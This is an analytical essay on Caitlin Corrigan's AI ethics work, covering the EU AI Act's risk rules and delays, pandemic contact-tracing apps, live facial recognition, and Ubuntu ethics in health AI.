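The white paper's first question was what "risk" means, and the Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition is close to the paper's risk intensity but includes nothing like reaction demand. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, an obligation that Lütge and colleagues had found missing in 2022. A company could use their questionnaire to look for risks, but it could not treat a legal duty as less urgent because the public was uninterested.

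According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Austria*, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans and the rules on AI literacy have applied since 2 February 2025. The rules on general-purpose models, governance and penalties followed on 2 August 2025. Most of the remaining rules, including most high-risk duties, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, which DLA Piper now calls the "original" date.

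The Commission called that timetable into question on 19 November 2025 by proposing its Digital Omnibus on AI. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the stated aim was to reduce administrative burdens while keeping high standards for safety and fundamental rights. WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda* (2025) describes a delay in implementation until as late as 2027. Under the proposal, the rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit would start to apply in December 2027 at the latest.

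*A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for a European Parliament committee, distinguishes administrative simplification from changes to the safeguards themselves. Delaying the Act's requirements has elements of both. It gives companies time to prepare, and the technical standards they need have been slow to arrive. But if faulty software rejects someone for a job in the meantime, that person lacks the Act's protection. Liberties wanted lawmakers to reject calls to "stop the clock" out of hand.

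The largest addition since the white paper concerns general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Veale and Quintais (2026) explain in *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* that lawmakers added these provisions during the legislative process. Developers must be transparent with regulators and the companies that use their models, and they also have duties on intellectual property. Models that pose "systemic risk" because of their capabilities or scale face stricter rules. According to LexBlog, enforcement starts in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones.

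These rules classify models very differently than the white paper does. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that, under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model is likely to count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. Computing power is easy to measure and doesn't depend on anyone's intuition, but it is a poor indicator of harm, since even a small hiring model can ruin careers. The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), has published work on evaluating models by their capability, behaviour and reach as well as by computing power.

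The white paper's method works for a known use but would be hard to apply to such a model, because a developer can't say how widespread or probable a harm will be without knowing what customers will build. The method can also underrate rare disasters. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers of the most capable ones to assess the risk of losing control of them. On the scale in the table, a loss of control that could harm millions of people might get 3 for prevalence, 3 for magnitude and 1 for probability. The total of 7 is below the car crash's 8, because ratings stop at 3 even for a much larger catastrophe.

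### AI agents and the 2026 forum

The institute returned to these questions at its Responsible AI Forum in Munich on 19 and 20 May 2026. In the opening session, Anne-Elisabeth Courrier of Nantes University argued that the Act was struggling to stay relevant when it was published. Its drafters had not anticipated AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. "For AI, five years is enormous. For a parliament, it's nothing," she said, and called for rules that lawmakers can revise continuously.

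Courrier is right about the speed, but the Act still covers agents. An agent that screens job applicants is still a high-risk hiring system. However, a provider must assess the risks before release, and an agent may choose steps that the provider did not foresee. Both the Act and the white paper call for reassessment throughout a system's life, but this helps only if someone notices the new behaviour in time.

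Lütge, on the same panel, was asked about accountability when AI acts autonomously. He stressed the responsibility of organisations and clear ways for people to obtain redress, which partly fills a gap in the 2022 method. Maak went further and wanted a renewed debate on existential risk, including where to set limits and when development should pause. The institute's account of the session includes no response from Lütge on pausing and no discussion of a specific way to keep control of advanced models.

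Corrigan had changed jobs by then and spoke at the forum as managing director of TUM TransforM. IEAI's *Q&A with Former Project Coordinator Caitlin Corrigan* describes her as the institute's former executive director and the former coordinator of alignAI, an EU-funded project on AI and human values. The project's test cases are education, news and mental health, according to IEAI's *Q&A with Project Leader Auxane Boch*.

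The institute has not published a revision of the scoring method under Corrigan's name. Her co-authors have continued with related work. IEAI's publications list includes a 2023 study of accountability and risk governance by Hohma, Boch, Lütge and Rainer Trauth. Hohma, Boch and Lütge also worked with Maria Pokholkova on a 2024 method for assessing whether credit-scoring software follows ethical principles. This is a narrower task than assessing all AI systems. The institute issued four Research Briefs in 2025, but the index in IEAI's *Research Briefs* lists only the quarter for each, without a title or an author, so it gives no evidence that Corrigan or anyone else has changed their view.

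IEAI's *TRAIF 2026 Panel on AI Accountability in the Public Sector* reports that Corrigan said at the forum that real change requires governments to carry out and fund the agreements they make. It reports no remark from her on agents, advanced models or loss of human control. When the moderators asked how governments could involve the communities most affected by AI, she recommended working towards a global baseline. She thought the process mattered most and that a binding framework was not necessarily the goal. In 2022 she had wanted legal control points for higher-risk systems in Europe. The two positions are compatible, since countries that cannot agree on a binding treaty can still pass binding laws at home, but her reported remarks do not cover which rules she would leave to each country.

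## Fairness, trust and local values in AI for health and public safety

Much of Corrigan's work on how governments use AI dates from the COVID-19 pandemic. On 15 April 2020 her institute, the IEAI, launched the Global AI Ethics Consortium (GAIEC), an academic network to study the use of data and AI against the virus. In its announcement, *The Global AI Ethics Consortium (GAIEC)* (2020), the institute argued that researchers had to examine these tools while governments were adopting them, and that this required several disciplines and international cooperation. Members planned to offer expertise at short notice, share research through a common repository and coordinate funding.

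The ten founding members came from nine institutions, including the universities of Cambridge, Tokyo and Melbourne, the Alan Turing Institute in London and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Luciano Floridi of Oxford and Shannon Vallor of Edinburgh joined later. The announcement listed no institutions in Africa or Latin America.

The announcement names Lütge as a founding member but does not mention Corrigan, who was involved through the research. According to IEAI's annual report for 2020, she and Lütge were the principal investigators of a GAIEC study on public trust and governments' use of AI in the pandemic, with Auxane Boch as researcher. They planned to compare China, Germany, Rwanda, Brazil and Israel, using existing statistics and surveys as well as expert interviews, and to estimate the long-term effects on what the public would accept. They modelled trust in the government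 and trust in the technology as separate influences, so a reliable app could still fail because people distrusted the ministry behind it. IEAI's list of selected publications includes several papers on pandemic technology, but none with a title that mentions a comparison of those five countries.

### The two pandemic briefs

Laura Lucaj and Corrigan wrote IEAI's April 2020 brief, *Ethical Implications of the Use of AI to Manage the COVID-19 Outbreak*. They based it on five principles from a 2018 framework by Lütge, Floridi and others. The principles are beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (people deciding for themselves), justice (shared benefits and no discrimination) and explicability. Explicability means that people can understand how an AI system reaches its decisions and hold someone accountable for them.

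These principles conflict in a pandemic, because tracking infected people may protect the public but override the autonomy of those tracked. Lucaj and Corrigan did not rank the principles but drew on tests that others had proposed, including a European Parliament briefing's advice to choose the option that restricts liberty least. They also took up the idea of Hu Yong, a professor at Peking University, that policymakers should define basic civil rights that hold even when privacy is weaker and strictly limit the use of crisis data outside public health. They warned of "mission creep", in which surveillance built for an emergency spreads to other purposes.

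They also treated a failure to share useful data as an ethical problem, since models cannot help anyone without data. This view is in tension with strict limits on data use. They proposed governance rules to settle who is responsible for shared data, but did not specify the rules.

Hospitals had to decide who should get scarce treatment. Lucaj and Corrigan wanted transparent trade-offs, consistent rules and a way to dispute decisions. They thought AI might have an advantage if it was trained fairly, because it would separate the decision from health workers with their own biases. That condition is hard to meet, because a model trained on records of who received intensive care would learn from the decisions of the same staff whose bias it was supposed to remove.

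IEAI's June 2020 brief, *Ethics and the Use of AI-based Tracing Tools*, has no named author. The annual report lists it under the study that Lütge and Corrigan led, which suggests that someone on that project wrote it, but only the institute can be credited with its claims.

Most of the apps it covers used Bluetooth. Each phone broadcast a code that changed several times a day, and nearby phones stored the code and the signal strength, which roughly indicated distance. If a user tested positive and reported it, other phones could check whether they had stored that person's codes. Decentralised apps kept the data on the phones, while centralised apps used a server to work out who was at risk. The table below condenses the institute's questions about such apps, which it based on the five principles.

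| Principle | Questions about a contact-tracing app |
|---|---|
| Beneficence | Is it necessary and proportionate, and does it work well enough? |
| Non-maleficence | Is its purpose limited, is the data secure, and is there a plan for shutting it down? |
| Autonomy | Is it voluntary, does it require consent, and can users erase their data? |
| Justice | Can everyone get it, does it work equally well for different groups, and did the public have a say? |
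| Explicability | Is the code open, and does anyone independent oversee the technology? |

The institute did not set a passing score or a rule for weighing good answers against bad ones. It relied on the hopeful argument that a private and transparent app earns trust, trust brings in more users, and more users make the app more effective. If so, what is ethical is mostly also good for public health.

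A government needs people's trust to get downloads only if people can refuse the app. The brief's appendix lists 43 national apps and marks just four as mandatory, but the label can be misleading. The main text describes China's app as voluntary, although people needed it to enter certain public places, and the appendix lists it as mandatory. Distrust can still do damage in other ways. South Korea sent text alerts about patients that were so detailed that people became afraid of being tested, and the government then promised to share personal information only as a last resort.

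The institute also argued that a country's political openness and its past experience with surveillance were "important determinants" of the kind of app it chose. Its ten case studies are weak evidence for this. Norway scored highest for openness, at 1.70 on an index from roughly −2.5 to 2.5, yet its first app collected location data centrally, and Amnesty International called it one of the most alarming mass surveillance tools. Singapore scored −0.06 and launched a voluntary app that didn't track location. Openness may matter more after a government makes a mistake, since Norway suspended its app within about two months of launch.

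### Fair to whom?

In 2022 Ellen Hohma, Ryan Burnell, Corrigan and Lütge published *Individuality and fairness in public health surveillance technology*, a survey of how users perceived contact-tracing apps. It followed an October 2021 IEAI Research Brief on how fairness problems arise in health surveillance and how developers might reduce them.

Individuality and fairness can be hard to combine. Suppose two people each spend twenty minutes near an infected person, one outdoors with a mask and the other in a small room without one. A Bluetooth app gives both the same warning. This treats them equally, but the first person may stay at home and lose a week's wages despite a very low risk of infection. To treat them as individuals, the app would have to know where they were and what precautions they took.

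*AI-powered public surveillance systems* (Fontes, Hohma and colleagues, 2022), which three of the survey's four authors worked on, makes this argument about Germany's Corona-Warn-App. According to the paper, the app's designers left out location data to protect privacy and to keep infected people from being shunned. Without that data, the health authorities couldn't tell whether an encounter had really been risky, and some people may have faced unnecessary restrictions. The app might have been fairer if users had consented to share more data. Fontes and her co-authors suggest that, between privacy and fairness, privacy might be the "malleable" value.

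But extra data would not help everyone equally. People without smartphones, many of them elderly, would get nothing from a more detailed app, and those who declined to share their location would get less precise warnings than those who agreed. Tailoring the app more closely to individuals could therefore make it less fair between groups, even if it became more accurate on average. Fontes and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they say that a system needs representative data as well as more data.

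People's willingness to share data also depends on what they expect the government to do with it afterwards. *How mass surveillance can crowd out installations of COVID-19 contact tracing apps* (2021) reports a survey from Israel, where the security service tracked phones without consent while the health ministry offered a voluntary app. About 53% of participants did not trust the government to delete the tracking data after the crisis, while 21% did. Only 27% thought the voluntary app would reduce their own chance of infection.

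Participants worried about privacy almost equally with both systems, 43% for the app and 42% for the compulsory tracking. By the June brief's reasoning, the app should have worried people much less, because it kept data on users' phones and its code was public. One national survey is not conclusive, but it suggests that careful design does little to build trust when the same government also runs a more intrusive system.

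### Conditions for public surveillance

Fontes and colleagues compare contact-tracing apps with live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and software checks their faces against a watchlist. Corrigan is the third of the paper's four authors. The four accept that governments might need such systems in a crisis or to fight crime, and propose three dimensions for judging them.

The functional dimension concerns how much personal data a system needs to be accurate. The consent dimension concerns whether people know about the system and can refuse it or withdraw later. The societal dimension concerns what the authorities could do with their new power, including uses nobody planned at the start. Switching off the cameras does not remove the societal risk, because data can outlast the system that collected it.

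The four derive conditions from these dimensions. Some uses of personal data are unacceptable in a democracy whatever their purpose. Civil society must have an equal place in the debate. Privacy, transparency and individual autonomy are "priority requirements", and the authorities must keep checking whether the surveillance is still necessary. The paper lists separate questions for policymakers and the public, and those for the public include whether people trust the authorities at all.

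A tracing app can meet these conditions if people can refuse to use it and the government limits its purpose and lifetime. But a voluntary app can quickly become mandatory, as Poland's quarantine app did. It was introduced as an alternative to police visits. At random times, it asked users to send a selfie from their place of quarantine within 20 minutes, and it checked them using facial recognition and location data. If no photo arrived in time, the app informed the authorities.

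Fontes and colleagues do not say what should happen when a system fails on one dimension and does well on the others. An official could answer every question honestly, find that nobody had consented, and still conclude that the benefits justified using the system.

### The case for a ban

The best argument for banning live facial recognition in public places starts from the paper's conditions. Fontes and colleagues point out that refusing to be scanned may mean giving up access to public space, so a person who has to cross a square to get to work has no real choice. If autonomy is a requirement, the technology fails it almost everywhere. Letting officials waive the requirement for a sufficiently important purpose would offer little protection against a government that calls every purpose important.

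Defenders could answer that a parliament can consent on everyone's behalf. German law already requires doctors and laboratories to report measles without asking the patient. But a doctor reports someone found to have a disease, whereas the camera checks everybody in case one of them is wanted.

Scanning crowds also produces many false alarms, even with accurate software. In 2015 police in Leicestershire, England, checked 90,000 people at a music festival against a Europol watchlist. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten of those people were on the list, and that the software recognised nine of them and wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the rest. The police would get about 99 alerts, and 90 of them would be wrong. Real error rates depend on ethnicity and gender, so some groups would be wrongly flagged more often than others. Police are also more likely to put cameras in areas with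 more recorded crime, where the extra arrests can then seem to justify more cameras.

The known benefits are modest by comparison. South Wales Police used the technology at more than 70 events between 2017 and 2019 and arrested 60 people, fewer than one per event. Some of those arrests may have prevented serious crimes, which the count doesn't measure. The digital rights campaigner Ella Jakubowska told Verdict that the harms vastly outweigh any limited benefit to the police. In the same article, Doffman, who defends the technology, called it valuable if "used properly", for example to find lost people with dementia.

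The EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, wanted a general ban on automated recognition of people's faces, voices, gait and other features in public. They feared people would no longer expect to be anonymous there. The AI Act's ban is narrower. It covers live use by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for certain victims of crime.

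A complete ban also avoids a problem with exceptions. Once a city has the cameras and software for a permitted search, the police can extend the watchlist without anyone on the street noticing, and outsiders would find it hard to check. Under a complete ban, the police would sometimes fail to find a missing child whom the system could have found. Even so, the case for banning live scanning of crowds looks stronger than the case for managing it with a list of questions. The case for a ban does not extend to a tracing app that people can decline and delete. Fontes and colleagues judge both technologies in one framework and give too little weight to whether people can refuse them.

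### Whose values guide health AI

Fontes, Corrigan and Lütge examined EU programmes in *Governing AI during a pandemic crisis* (2023). They used a repository of AI and robotics solutions, launched in 2020, to identify the tasks people hoped AI would take over, and concluded that the pandemic had sped up adoption of these tools. They say the European Commission promoted AI while also setting principles and standards for trustworthy AI. The repository is more useful for learning what people hoped for than what the tools achieved. For example, a list of disinfection robots cannot show whether fewer patients caught the virus.

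The EU's principles are meant to protect values that Europeans consider fundamental, and other societies may rank values differently. In their April 2020 brief, Lucaj and Corrigan warned that poorer countries might lack the capacity to use new health tools, and that their health systems might not collect enough data for AI to reflect local needs. More money and data would help with both problems but would not settle whose values should guide the tools.

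As a co-founder of the Responsible AI Network – Africa (RAIN-Africa), Corrigan has approached this partly through teaching. In 2023 she published the book *AI Ethics in Higher Education: Insights from Africa and Beyond* with Simon Atuah Asakipaam, Jerry John Kponyo and Lütge. The book's subject fits her earlier recommendation of education that leads to accreditation. The content of the courses also matters, because an engineer who has learned only European principles may not notice what they leave out.

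Her 2023 conference paper with Lameck Mbangula Amugongo and Nicola J. Bidwell, *Invigorating Ubuntu Ethics in AI for Healthcare*, proposes Ubuntu as one source of other principles and connects it with equitable care. Ubuntu is an ethical tradition from southern Africa, often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. It holds that people become fully human through care and mutual obligation, so an action should be judged by its effects on relationships as well as on individuals.

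A hypothetical example shows what Ubuntu could change. A clinic wants software that predicts which tuberculosis patients are likely to stop taking their medicine. Designers who start from the individual would ask each patient for consent, keep the prediction confidential and explain it to the patient. Those who start from Ubuntu would also ask families and local health workers what the software should be for, and check that the people who supplied the data benefit from it. They might treat a high risk score as a reason for others to help, perhaps with transport to the clinic, and not just as a sign that the patient is unreliable.

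The contrast is smaller than it appears, because justice, one of the five principles, already includes shared benefits, and the June 2020 brief called for public engagement. But the principles do not specify how much a patient owes to other people, which matters when the patient and the community disagree.

Suppose the village health committee asks for the names of patients with high scores so that neighbours can support them. One woman refuses to be named because she expects her neighbours to avoid her if they know. On a strict view of autonomy, her refusal decides the matter. Ubuntu can support either side. Her recovery protects the whole village, so perhaps she owes her neighbours some cooperation. But a community that shuns a sick member has failed in its obligations to her, which weakens its claim to know.

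The second reading is more convincing, and South Korea's alerts give a practical reason for it. If patients learn that a diagnosis will become public, some will avoid the clinic, and the disease will spread further. The software could give the committee the number of patients who need help and let the woman choose one person to support her. If she stopped treatment and put others at risk, health officials might have grounds to act without her consent, but a system centred on the individual could allow that too, as Germany's reporting rules do.

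It is also unclear who would speak for the village. A committee of elders may not represent younger women or people who already face stigma, and its members could present their own preferences as the community's good. Before such a dispute arises, developers who want to use Ubuntu in a health system would need to decide who represents the community and which decisions stay with the patient.
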